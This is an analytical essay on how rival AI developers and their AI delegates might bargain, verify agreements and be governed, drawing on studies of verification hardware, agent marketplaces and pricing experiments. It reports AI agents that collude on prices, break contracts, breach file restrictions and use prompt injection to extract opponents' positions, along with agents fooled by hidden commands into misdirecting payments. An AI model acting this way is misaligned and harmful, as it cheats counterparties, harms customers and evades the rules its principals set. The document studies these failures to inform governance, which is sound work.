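Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial answer, called a safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require the parties to agree on who should get what. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the delegates would have bargained without the change.

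In the earlier example, two delegates each demand 4 or 6 of a market worth 10, and both firms get nothing if both delegates demand 6. Suppose the owners agree beforehand that after such a clash an arbitrator will give each firm 3 and keep the rest as a fee. They also instruct their delegates to choose demands as if a clash still meant getting nothing. The delegates then make the same demands as before, and the outcome changes only if they clash, in which case each firm gets 3 instead of 0.

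The instruction to bargain as if there were no arbitrator is essential. A delegate that expects to get nothing from a clash will demand 6 only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is below one third. If it expects to get 3 from a clash, it will demand 6 whenever that chance is below two thirds. Without the instruction, making clashes less damaging would therefore make them more common, and a firm that would otherwise have got 6 from a cautious rival could end up with 3. A human negotiator who knew about the arbitrator would find it hard to follow the instruction, but a developer may be able to build a delegate that follows it.

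The method does not change the original demands, so a firm that would have given in and accepted 4 still gets 4. The owners also have to choose the fallback. One that gives A 4 and B 2 would also be better for both than a fight, so they may argue over the fallback too. If they fail to agree, the worst result is the fight they already risked. A would also gain by secretly letting its delegate count on the arbitrator while B's delegate did not. B therefore needs to know how A's delegate actually values a clash, and B cannot verify this from the rules A publishes for the delegate.

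## Checking that firms and states keep their word

Two boards that have agreed to keep their check-ins can still break the agreement in secret. A court could fine a firm that cheats, but rival states have no court over them, and rival firms may not want to show a judge what they agreed. The only sanction each side can count on is to stop keeping its own half of the agreement, and that threat works only if it can find out when the other side cheats. Where they can't rely on a court, both sides therefore need verification, a way to check that the other is doing what it agreed to do.

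### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose the boards face the same choice every month, with the same payoffs as before. Each firm gets 3 while both keep their check-ins, 2 when both drop them, and 4 if it alone drops them. Each board keeps its check-ins until it discovers that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own for good. The threat is believable because once one board drops its check-ins, the other does best by dropping its own too.

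Let d be the weight a board gives next month's payoff relative to this month's. At d = 0.9, it values 10 points next month as much as 9 today. Let k be the number of months a firm can cheat before its rival finds out. A cheat gets 4 a month for k months and 2 a month after that. The first k months carry 1 − d^k of the total weight and later months carry d^k, so the weighted average payoff from cheating is 4(1 − d^k) + 2d^k = 4 − 2d^k a month. Honesty yields 3 a month. Restraint therefore holds if d^k ≥ 1/2, which means the board must value a point on the day of discovery at least half as much as a point today.

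The last column of the table adds a penalty of 1 point for each month after discovery, which a court or a group of allies might impose. The condition then becomes d^k ≥ 1/3.

| Months before discovery (k) | Lowest d if the rival only stops cooperating | Lowest d with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A board with d = 0.9 will refrain from cheating if discovery takes no more than six months, or no more than ten months when the penalty applies. Detecting cheating four months sooner can therefore deter this board as well as the penalty does, so faster detection can replace some enforcement.

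Most companies are patient enough for this. One that discounts the future by 10% a year would keep the agreement even if a breach took more than six years to discover. AI rivals may be less patient because they expect the contest to end soon. If the same company also sees a 5% chance each month that the contest ends and the agreement stops mattering, a breach would have to be discovered within eleven months to deter it.

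The calculation fails if one undetected breach secures a permanent lead. Suppose a firm gains such a lead by dropping its check-ins for six months without being caught, and gets 4 a month from then on. The formula still applies if its rival finds out in the fifth month. But if the rival doesn't find out until the seventh, its threat has no effect, and the firm does better by cheating, however patient it is. A later penalty may not work either, since the firm may be strong enough to ignore it.

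Real inspections seldom catch cheating after a fixed delay. If a cheat has a probability p of being caught each month, the condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + p). A method that catches a cheat in 20% of months requires a d of at least 0.83. Three independent methods of that quality together catch a cheat in 49% of months, which lowers the required d to 0.67.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of redundancy. This working paper for the research institute RAND, which had not yet been peer reviewed, draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, and looks for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing. The verifier has to check that a party's declared uses of computing follow the rules and that it has no large undeclared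 uses. The paper describes six layers of verification, three that rely on devices and three that rely on people.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Developers of the largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are harder to hide than code. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, meter its power, and compare both with the owner's records. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 300,000 chip-days of computing in a 30-day month. If the records account for only 270,000, 1,000 chips could have spent the whole month on secret work.

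The owner can also hide those 1,000 chips without leaving a gap in the records. Chips rarely run at full efficiency, so inspectors have to estimate how much computing the declared work needed. If the owner can overstate that amount by a tenth of the data centre's capacity, the totals still match. To catch this, inspectors would need to work out how efficiently a declared task could have run on a known set of chips and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

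Inspections also miss sites that inspectors don't know about, and large collections of chips scattered over many small sites. Satellite images and public information can help, though Baker and colleagues class them as less robust supplements. The three layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. All three could expose hidden sites as well as false records.

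Whistleblowing works better when more people know the secret. Suppose each of them has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in any month. With 100 people, the chance of exposure is 87% a month, but with ten it is 18%. A state can lower the chance of exposure by keeping the group small and choosing its most loyal engineers.

A data centre's owner and its government have to let inspectors and their meters in. Whistleblowers need protection from the government they are reporting on, and Baker and colleagues treat state suppression as a problem that any whistleblower programme has to solve. Intelligence agencies need nobody's permission, but other countries will find it hard to check what they report. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how effective they would be. The metering equipment will take longer, because somebody still has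 to design or identify suitable sensors, manufacture them and install them.

### Hardware that keeps a log or blocks a run

The first of Baker and colleagues' layers uses security features built into the chip to ensure that it loads only approved software and records traces of what it does. A verifier can then analyse these traces without seeing the owner's secrets. Some versions of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

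The verifier has to trust the chip, however, and a state that makes its own chips could build one that keeps a false log. To detect this, the verifier could scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design, but how to do so is still a research problem. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out a more ambitious design, called a flexHEG. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexHEG as a sealed, tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small supervisor processor that monitors everything the chip does. The device could count the operations in a training run, limit the amount of data, or stop the chip from running without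 a licence.

A flexHEG can enforce an agreement as well as verify it, because it can refuse to work. If the hardware stops a forbidden run before it starts, a cheat can't benefit before being caught, and the other side doesn't need to threaten anything. But whoever sets the supervisor's rules has power over a rival's computers, and few governments would buy chips that an adversary could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects an honest owner from abuse, but the parties would have to ensure that a state caught cheating could not veto its own punishment.

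A flexHEG can't check what runs on chips without one, including those already sold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding the system to existing chips as well as building it into new ones. Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. Manufacturers would have to adopt the design, owners would have to accept it, and rival states would each have to examine it for hidden weaknesses.

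*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules" in 2025, and proposed pursuing two simpler measures in parallel. Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down when its licence runs out. A fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, which makes it hard to assemble a large cluster in secret. Either measure could limit the damage a breach does before anyone finds it.

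### Checking a claim about training or deployment

A rival that knows how much computing a company used still doesn't know what the company trained. To show what it trained, the company can offer a proof of learning. It saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used between copies. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

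Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 intervals and fakes 50 of them. A verifier that repeats 50 intervals chosen at random has about a 93% chance of including at least one fake, using 5% of the original computing. The verifier must also recognise the fake. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding then differs slightly, so the verifier has to accept near matches. A dishonest company can try to keep its fakes within that tolerance, or write code and data designed to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

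The same idea applies after release. A company could send a cautious model for safety testing and then give customers a different one. If the verifier can rerun a sample of real answers on the model that passed the tests, it can detect the switch. The same check would help with readable commitments, where a firm can show one program and run another.

Both checks need access to the model, its code and its data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose rerunning the work on trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides can physically guard. Another layer of their scheme uses network taps, devices vetted by both sides that copy the data passing between chips. Analysis software could then search the copied data for work that does not match the owner's claims. Either method might be added to existing data centres, but trusted clusters do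 not yet exist, and how to analyse the copied data is still an unsolved problem.

Proofs of this kind cover only declared runs, so a verifier also needs the chip counts to show that no runs are missing. The proofs are also only as useful as the rule they check. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier proves that a company used fewer than a given number of operations, somebody must still show that staying below that number makes the model safe. A company with better training methods can train a more dangerous model with the same number of operations.

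### Evaluators inside the company

None of these devices could detect whether firm A's directors held a serious meeting with their chief executive, because the chips use the same power either way. An outside evaluator working inside the company could attend the meeting, read the minutes, and ask engineers which tests they skipped. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators.

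Evaluators can look at practices that leave no trace in a data centre, such as how managers respond to a bad test result. But they can miss what happens in another building or what staff have agreed to hide from them. Baker and colleagues say the value of interviews also depends on how well the people involved can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could easily abuse them.

The company has to grant access, and it can withdraw it from an evaluator who causes trouble unless a law or contract prevents this. An evaluator who fears losing access, or is paid by the company, has a reason to be lenient. Both sides also need someone neutral, as they do for an audit of test results. For states, the equivalent is admitting a foreign inspector to a national laboratory, which is a much larger concession.

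This method needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. Whether it makes an agreement hold depends on who receives the evaluator's reports. Reports that go only to the host company may improve its safety, but its rival learns nothing and the k in the boards' calculation stays the same. The rival needs at least a regular statement that the company is complying, and prompt notice when it is not.

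### ARIA's bet on agents that contract with strangers

ARIA has made the clearest funded bet that technology can take over more of this work, a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust (*Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, 2026). The programme's thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), argues that if agents can lower the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and enforcing agreements, people can make deals that are now too small to bother with. In its example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small fee to enter their street. At present, a council can either close the street to vehicles or leave residents to breathe the fumes.

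ARIA divides what such agents need into alignment, intelligence and coordination. It leaves the first two to the AI industry and concentrates on coordination, because it thinks researchers can make progress there even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This position is nearly the opposite of the view that aligned delegates will work out how to cooperate by themselves.

The thesis relies on cryptography that can calculate with encrypted data or prove that a calculation was done correctly, and on secure hardware, which is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA would use hardware for low-stakes deals, and cryptography for high-stakes ones where the calculation is small or the parties can wait for it. An agreement between leading AI companies fits neither tool well, because the stakes are very high and a training run is among the largest calculations anyone performs.

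ARIA wants agents to use these tools to find out what security their owners need, negotiate with other agents, design a suitable procedure, and report back in a way the owner can check. By the end of the programme, it hopes to have shown the tools working in the real world, gathered evidence that they are trustworthy, and persuaded some companies to adopt them. The main test will be the Arena, which ARIA's *Scaling Trust* website describes as a physical site in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading and operating machines. Agents will score points for completing their tasks and for following their security rules, and other teams will earn rewards for breaking the agents' security. The initial prize pool is £8 million.

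There are few results so far. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* team now expects to open the Arena in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, so no competition has yet tested the tools. The programme also funded 14 short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro said his team had got two AI agents to negotiate a contract and turn it into a smart contract on a blockchain. He said agents can use this method to set up enforcement that nobody can undermine.

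That may be true of money the contract already holds. Suppose each board pays a deposit into a smart contract and loses the deposit if it drops its check-ins. A firm gains 1 point by cheating for a month, so a deposit of more than 1 is enough to deter it if discovery is certain, and more than 4 if the chance of discovery is one in four. But a person or device must still report whether the check-in took place, and both firms must believe the report, so a smart contract can replace the official who collects a fine more easily than it can replace the inspector.

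The language-model agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Forbidding breaches, or giving the agents incentives based on repeated dealings, made them more reliable, but often with a substantial loss of value.

The programme's scope has also shifted. The first version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust* thesis, from November 2025, listed commitment devices, identity for agents, and regulation among the important problems that ARIA did not expect to fund. The February 2026 version dropped the list and left those limits to the call for proposals. It also proposes research on when credible commitments make better outcomes possible. The call invites work on tamper-resistant sensors, which could be useful in monitored data centres.

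Easier bargaining would not help the boards, because reaching agreement already takes no effort in their payoff table. Better proofs and sensors might help if they showed each board what the other was doing. Even the delivery example depends on an institution, since a driver who can legally use the street for free has no reason to pay. ARIA asks what role regulation will play and who will decide the rules for the whole system. The Arena should give good evidence on whether agents can trade safely with strangers, but much less on whether rivals will give up an advantage.

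### Which gaps engineers can close

We can separate the engineering gaps from the political ones by supposing that every device works perfectly and seeing what is still missing. Perfect devices would solve the problems of estimating a chip's efficiency, spotting disguised code, comparing a chip with its design, and sealing a box against tampering. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the device-based layers until research has advanced substantially. They call for funding, pilot programmes, and trials in which experts try to defeat the equipment, all of which a company or government can start before any treaty exists.

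Even a perfect meter works only if the party being checked allows it to be installed. Nuclear agreements partly solve this problem by presuming that a party that refuses inspection has broken the rules, but the parties first have to agree to that. Trade offers another partial solution. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to many countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that it could replace broad bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. A buyer might then accept monitors in exchange for the chips, but this gives no leverage over a state that can make enough of its own.

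Governments may become more willing to make an agreement after a disaster or a narrow escape. Baker and colleagues point to the rapid cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But if a crisis makes states willing to agree while the equipment for checking compliance is still a prototype, they will have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

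The parties also need someone to decide whether an alarm reflects a real breach. Suppose the equipment raises a false alarm in 5% of months, and each party responds to any alarm by leaving the agreement for good. An agreement between two honest parties would then last 20 months on average. An investigation can prevent this, but it takes time, and the k in the boards' calculation has to cover the whole delay until punishment begins. With d = 0.9 and no added penalty, the boards' agreement can survive a delay of six months. A sensor that finds a breach within one month leaves investigators five months to convince both sides, and a faster sensor can add at most one more.

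## Bargaining by AI agents and the people outside the bargain

Unlike the two boards, real rivals seldom have identical payoffs. A firm well ahead may prefer racing to joint restraint unless the others pay it to hold back. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such payments can settle many conflicts when bargaining costs are low, and some writers now expect AI agents to make those costs very low.

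### Coase's argument and its conditions

Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door $100 a day, and a filter that stops it costs $60 a day. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory fits the filter because that is cheaper than compensating the laundry. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can pay it $80 a day to fit the filter, and each gains $20 a day. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it.

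The argument assumes that negotiating and policing the deal costs almost nothing. If it costs $50 a day, a deal that saves $40 a day is not worth making. A factory with the right to emit smoke then keeps emitting it, while a factory without that right still installs the filter. So when bargaining is expensive, the law affects how much smoke there is as well as who pays.

Coase's argument has three other conditions. First, the law must make clear who has which right, or the laundry may prefer to sue rather than pay. Second, the parties must be few, or at least unable to block the deal to demand a larger share. If the factory needs the consent of a hundred neighbours, each can refuse until it gets most of the gain. Third, the laundry needs some way to make the factory run the filter after taking the money.

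### Krier's case for agents that bargain for everyone

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of the time and expense of bargaining. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his view, governments impose uniform rules largely because millions of people cannot find one another, state exact terms and reach a deal. A personal agent could do this for its owner all day, using preferences as detailed as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

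When Krier lived in London, residents got cars banned from his neighbourhood at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. AI agents could instead negotiate a fee for taxis to pass through and let emergency trips pass free. A health insurer's agent could offer a discount to customers who let their own agents discourage sugary purchases, as an alternative to taxing everyone's sugar. The agents of 10,000 poor residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price for a factory's extra emissions. Krier would keep some questions out of the market, such as a neighbourhood's character, and each person could have an equal vote on them regardless of wealth.

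Krier accepts that AI agents cannot decide who starts with which right. A poor farmer may sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Who starts with a right therefore affects both who ends up richer and which deal the parties reach. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have already established and leave any changes to democratic politics.

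Krier's answer to holdouts is less convincing. He imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. The owners form a club, each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer with the same payout for all. Krier says that exaggerating would not increase anyone's payout. But if the payout has to satisfy the most demanding member, any member can push it up. If there are ten owners, the most demanding wants $60,000, and the developer would pay up to $1 million in total, honest entries produce a payout of $60,000 each. One owner who enters $90,000 raises everyone's payout to $90,000, and the developer still accepts because the total is $900,000. If the developer fixes the payout instead, owners have no reason to lie, but a single owner who wants more can stop the project.

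Krier adds two safeguards. Owners who habitually name absurd prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they claim, and a coalition that blocks a project would compensate the people who lose out as a result. Both might work, but a stubborn owner will not agree to either voluntarily, so someone needs the power to impose them.

Krier gives that kind of power to the state, which he calls a "framework guarantor". Reputation scores and automatic escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, could enforce small deals, but courts would have to deal with a company that refuses to pay. The state would also define property rights, run the criminal law, protect constitutional rights and limit what agents may agree to. Bargaining offers little protection against someone who wants to release a pathogen, and Krier thinks the state must prohibit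 risks on that scale outright. So even on his account, dealing with a race that could end in catastrophe is largely the state's job.

Rulers are harder to hold to their promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would help deter governments from cheating their citizens. He also suggests that bargaining by agents might one day help with disputes between states, but states also have no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

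### What cheap bargaining can spoil

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues start from the same idea but reach a more guarded conclusion. They point out that much of the cost of using a market is the human labour of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. Agents could do this work cheaply, and could also protect buyers from contracts that exploit common mistakes, such as phone plans that profit when customers misjudge how much they will use.

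But some friction can be useful, because removing it can create new coordination failures. When AI makes it easy to send tailored job applications, each applicant gains by sending more, but employers then receive so many that it is harder to pick the right person. Some remedies deliberately restore friction by charging fees. The internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge agents for each visit, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social networks may have to charge for each post.

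Shahidi and colleagues are also unsure who would get the gains, and they treat the overall effect on welfare as something for researchers to measure. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge the same price for the same thing, and it largely did not. Sellers may respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. A customer's agent may also belong to the platform it shops on, and may steer the customer towards whatever suits the platform.

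They observe that people settle partly because their time is valuable, whereas an agent can start months earlier and haggle for longer. This helps when looking for a holiday rental, but two AI companies negotiating a slowdown keep racing while they talk, so longer talks delay the slowdown.

### Paying the leader to hold back

Suppose joint restraint gives a leader and a follower 3 each, while a race gives the leader 3.5 and the follower 1. The leader would reject restraint on equal terms because it does better in the race. But restraint is worth 6 in total and the race only 4.5, so the follower could pay the leader enough to make restraint better for both.

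| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Restraint, no payment | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Restraint, follower pays 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Restraint, follower pays 1.25 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 6 |
| Restraint, follower pays 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If the follower pays the leader any amount between 0.5 and 2, both do better under restraint than in the race. Nash's bargaining solution is a payment of 1.25, which gives each a gain of 0.75. If no payment is possible, the race is not a coordination failure, because the follower can offer the leader nothing better than racing. In practice, restraint depends on whether the follower can make a payment that the leader will believe in and then honour.

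If the follower pays everything in advance, the leader can take the 1.25 and race anyway, for a total of 4.75. If the follower is due to pay afterwards, it can benefit from the leader's restraint and then refuse to pay. To limit both risks, the follower could deposit 1.25 in escrow with a neutral party, which releases a tenth of it after each month in which inspectors confirm that the leader held back. Neither side could then cheat the other out of more than a small part of the money. But the leader may still gain more from a secret head start than it loses in payments, and the follower may use the leader's pause to overtake it. Preventing either would require inspection, and probably separate deposits.

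If one firm agreed to pay a rival in the same country to hold back, a court could enforce the contract, provided that competition law allows such a deal. States have no such court, so a state that is behind in the race might offer the leader something it can later withdraw, such as a supply of chips or access to its market. The threat to withdraw it works only while the leader still needs it. Chips would also make the leader stronger if the race resumed.

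The payment depends on both knowing who is ahead. If each believes it is the leader, each wants at least 3.5, but restraint yields only 6 between them. This is the problem of hidden information again, and more bargaining skill would not remove it. If there are more followers, each would like the others to pay. Payments can also attract new racers, because a company with no real interest in racing may start a project to sell its own restraint once it sees a leader paid to stop. The parties could limit this by agreeing on a list of members and a cut-off date, but someone has to refuse latecomers.

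### What AI negotiators do in tests

Nobody has tested AI agents on a bargain like this. Researchers have tested them on ordinary purchases and negotiation exercises, where the stakes are low but the outcomes are easy to measure.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another. An early version covered 253 participants from more than 50 countries and about 120,000 negotiations, and the number of negotiations later passed 180,000. In some exercises the agents divided a fixed amount, while in others they could create extra value by finding terms that suited both sides. Another language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. Those with more dominant instructions got more for themselves from the deals they reached, but created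 less value with the other side.

The agent that was best at claiming value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of the field. The agent with the best results overall reasoned step by step before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep that reasoning from its opponent. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

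Leaks of this kind matter to the follower, which would naturally tell its delegate never to pay more than 2. This limit stops the delegate from accepting a deal worse than the race, but a leader that gets the delegate to reveal it can demand 1.99 and keep almost all the gain from the deal.

Everyone in the competition used the same underlying model, so the differences came from the instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model instead. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each and had AI agents trade the employees' belongings in an internal marketplace. An AI interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and nobody could intervene after that. The employees handed over the goods sold in one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

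Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model at the time, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest. Participants did not know which model they had.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | $2.68 more |
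| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less |
| Perceived fairness (1 to 7, with 4 as fair) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12 or 13% of that, whether buying or selling. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

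The volunteers in this pilot worked for the company that makes both models and had little reason to exploit one another. The price estimates also cover only completed deals. Still, it is troubling that people did not notice their losses, because a principal that cannot tell its delegate is losing has no reason to replace it.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices in Anthropic's market, which seems to conflict with the competition's results. The results may differ because the contestants designed and refined whole strategies, whereas the employees mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. Anthropic acknowledged a tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents affected performance.

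In an AI race, the leader is also likely to have the better negotiator. A follower could pay close to 2 for restraint without realising that 1.25 was available. It might rent the strongest model on the market, but the supplier could be the rival it is bargaining with.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, studied a different weakness using a simulated market where agents acting for customers bought meals or building work from agents acting for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When given the three best matches to start with, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, they chose worse from longer lists. Raising the number of results from three to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning,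 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. First proposals won between 60 and 100% of the time and third proposals hardly ever did, so a business gained more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the business that planted them.

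These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the gap between strong and weak agents may remain even as both improve. If a follower's delegate takes the first acceptable offer, the leader can set the terms by making an offer first.

### Sellers that keep prices high

A cartel is also a successful bargain. Suppose a product costs $4 to make, and customers would take ten units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Competition pushes the price down to $4, but sellers that act together earn the most by charging $7.

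| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $4 | 6 | $0 | $18 |
| Cartel | $7 | 3 | $9 | $4.50 |

The sellers gain $9 and the customers lose $13.50. To be protected, the customers need a rule that sellers have no right to fix prices, however good the customers' own agents are. Someone who follows Coase could argue that more bargaining would be enough, because customers with agents could pay the sellers $10 to go back to charging $4, and both groups would be better off than under the cartel. But the customers would then be paying $10 to get back a price that competition had given them for free.

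Language models can arrive at high prices without negotiating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models repeatedly set prices for competing sellers. The models kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that agents tended to raise their prices after a competitor raised its own and to lower them after a competitor's cut, which makes undercutting less profitable. Fish and colleagues also inserted worries about a price war into the agents' written reasoning and reran the experiment from that point. The agents then set higher prices, which is evidence that the reasoning affected their decisions.

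*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market with stronger price competition, in which products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. Older pricing algorithms usually push prices down to about cost in this market. Excluding one algorithm that tends to keep prices high, 20 of 21 pairings of these algorithms ended in the competitive range after ten million rounds.

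With language models, the result depended on how the seller used them. Models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round could keep prices high when they played each other. Models that saw only a summary and assigned probabilities to different prices every 25 rounds moved their prices towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one model set a high price, the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both charged more than cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions can miss the cause of high prices.

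Models of different sizes can also collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that the larger model may set a high price and the smaller one follow it. Differences in patience weakened collusion. An instruction not to collude worked better and brought prices down almost to cost. This remedy is technically simple, but a seller that adopts it gives up profit, so a regulator would have to require the instruction and check that sellers use it. Sellers can also divide the market instead of fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided up products without communicating.

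None of these agents needed a contract, a mediator or a view of its rival's code, so forbidding agents to negotiate would not keep prices competitive. The mediator would work as well for a cartel as it does for the boards, and verification tools could also help a cartel. A meter that proves a company stayed within a limit on training can also prove that it kept to a cartel's production quota. Both agreements restrict output, so telling them apart requires judging how they affect people who never signed them.

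### People with no seat at the table

The leader and the follower might also find a deal that gives them more than restraint does. Suppose they could pool their research and release a dangerous system early, which would give them a payoff of 3.6 each but expose everyone else to harm worth 5. Joint restraint gives them 3 each and harms nobody. Two delegates that considered only their principals' payoffs would choose the early release, and more capable delegates would find that deal sooner.

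Krier replies that the people at risk would have agents too. A coalition of these people could offer the firms more than the extra 1.2 the firms gain from the release and still avoid a much larger loss. For people who cannot afford an agent, he suggests something like a public defender, or vouchers for computing. Such bargaining would help where people know about the danger and can act before the release. It does nothing for people not yet born, and unless the law already forbids the release, the public has to pay firms not to endanger it. Krier's own rule that the state must prohibit catastrophic risks is the better protection here.

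Critch's Production Web is a story about automated companies that gradually crowd out people. He worried that the companies' systems might bargain very well over simple goals such as output but badly over human ones. Two delegates can agree on how many tonnes of steel each plant will make and count the tonnes afterwards. They would find it harder to state what a river means to the town beside it, and so harder to put that into a contract, even if both aim to protect the town.

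Shahidi and colleagues offer some support for this, though they are writing about houses. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an agent. A buyer may care about schools, noise, light, the journey to work and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing so many preferences can add up to a bad choice. In a harmless example from Anthropic's market, an agent judged its owner's taste well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

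Agents may get better at learning what their users want. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices its user keeps choosing houses near parks and asks whether green space matters to them. That could help an individual buyer, but a town also has to settle disagreements among its residents before any delegate can speak for it.

Another reply is that people can express many of their aims as simple limits. If the law caps the mercury in a town's river, the town does not have to explain everything it values about the river, and the companies' delegates can bargain over steel as hard as they like within the cap. But someone outside the bargain has to set the cap, and extend it when the companies find a cheaper pollutant it does not cover.

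## Rules, sanctions and contracts for AI agents

A cap on mercury protects a town only if the companies' AI delegates obey it. People who doubt technical solutions expect institutions to enforce the cap, because an institution can punish whoever breaks a rule. Researchers have begun to test this idea on a small scale by building institutions for language-model agents out of written rules, guards, fines, leaders and contracts, then counting how often the agents misbehave.

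### Stating a rule and blocking a breach

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares rules that an agent only reads with rules that outside software enforces. The main study has 2,304 episodes of an office task in which an AI planner working for an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to finish the job. Alpha has its own specialist, but another organisation, Beta, has a better one. The planner may send the file to Beta only with approval or, in some cases, after an authorised clean-up of its contents. Summarising or relabelling the file does not lift the restriction.

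Sending the file to Beta was always worth 10 points, and asking for approval was worth 9. Doing the work inside Alpha was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the pressure level. Four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 Mini, played the planner under six treatments, with 384 episodes per treatment.

| Treatment | Episodes with a breach | Tasks finished without a breach |
|---|---|---|
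| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
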